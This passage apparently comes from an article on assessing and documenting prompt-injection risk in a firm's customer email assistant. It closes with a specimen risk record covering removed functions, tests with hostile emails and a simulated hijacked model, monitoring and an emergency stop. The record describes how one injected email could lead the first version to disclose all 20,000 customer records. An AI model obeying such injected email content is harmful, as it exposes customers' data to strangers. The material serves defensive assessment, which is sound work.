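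These triggers work only if someone notices the change. Sotiropoulos recommends keeping the system prompt under version control, which records every edit. The firm can require a review before any edit goes live. It also needs scheduled checks, because a supplier may change something without telling it. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" as ranging from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for low-risk ones.

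### Can documentation replace security?

A firm can document the risk without reducing it. It can copy a template, record that it "considered" prompt injection and leave the assistant's permissions unchanged. The paperwork may even do harm if managers treat a completed form as proof of safety. Capita had ISO 27001 accreditation but was still breached and fined.

A specific record can reveal a risk that nobody has taken responsibility for, although the objection holds for records that only list good intentions. Before the assessment, the developers may have assumed that the security team had approved access to every customer record, while the security team assumed that the customer-service managers had. A manager who has to sign the sentence "a stranger could obtain all 20,000 records by sending one email" has a strong reason to refuse or pay for a fix.

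This argument is about incentives, and it depends on the owner having the power to say no. One practical check is what the assessment changed. Here the firm removed four functions, added an alert and a limit on replies, and fixed a bug. If an assessment of an agent with wide access changes nothing, a firm should suspect it was only a formality.

### A specimen record

The record below fits on about a page. The test scripts and full results would be in an appendix.

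| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Customer email assistant, version 2; 1 December 2026 |
| Purpose | Answer routine contract questions; forward everything else to staff |
| Untrusted content | New emails, which anyone can send. The model cannot read attachments, older messages or customer records |
| Data and tools | Software opens one record, matched to the sender's registered address. The model has no tools and returns one label |
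| Outbound channels | Prewritten replies to the registered address; email text to the model supplier |
| Worst outcome, version 1 | A stranger obtains all 20,000 records by sending one email. **Not accepted** |
| Functions removed | Free record search, choice of recipient, free-text replies, reading of attachments and older messages |
| Test 1: imitation of a hijacked model | 1,200 outputs. One bug, involving a shared email address; fixed, and all tests repeated without failure |
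| Test 2: hostile emails | 300 different emails, no wrong labels; upper limit about 1% if real attacks are similar. An adaptive tester found four successful emails in two days. None exposed another customer's data |
| Test 3: ordinary emails | Of 500 past enquiries, 310 answered correctly, 186 forwarded to staff, 4 answered wrongly. Version 1 answered 450 correctly |
| Residual risk | Wrong answers to customers; disclosure to someone using a customer's mailbox; replies to outdated addresses |
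| Not verified | The supplier's training methods and internal filters. The assessment gives them no credit |
| Monitoring | Alerts for any reply to an unregistered address and for more than three replies to one customer in a day |
| Emergency stop | The duty manager disables automatic replies; staff take over the mailbox |
| Decision | Version 2 approved. Residual risk accepted by M. Okafor, operations director, who can withdraw the system at any time |
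| Next review | 1 June 2027, or before any change to the model, prompt, software, tools, permissions or data sources; immediately after an incident |
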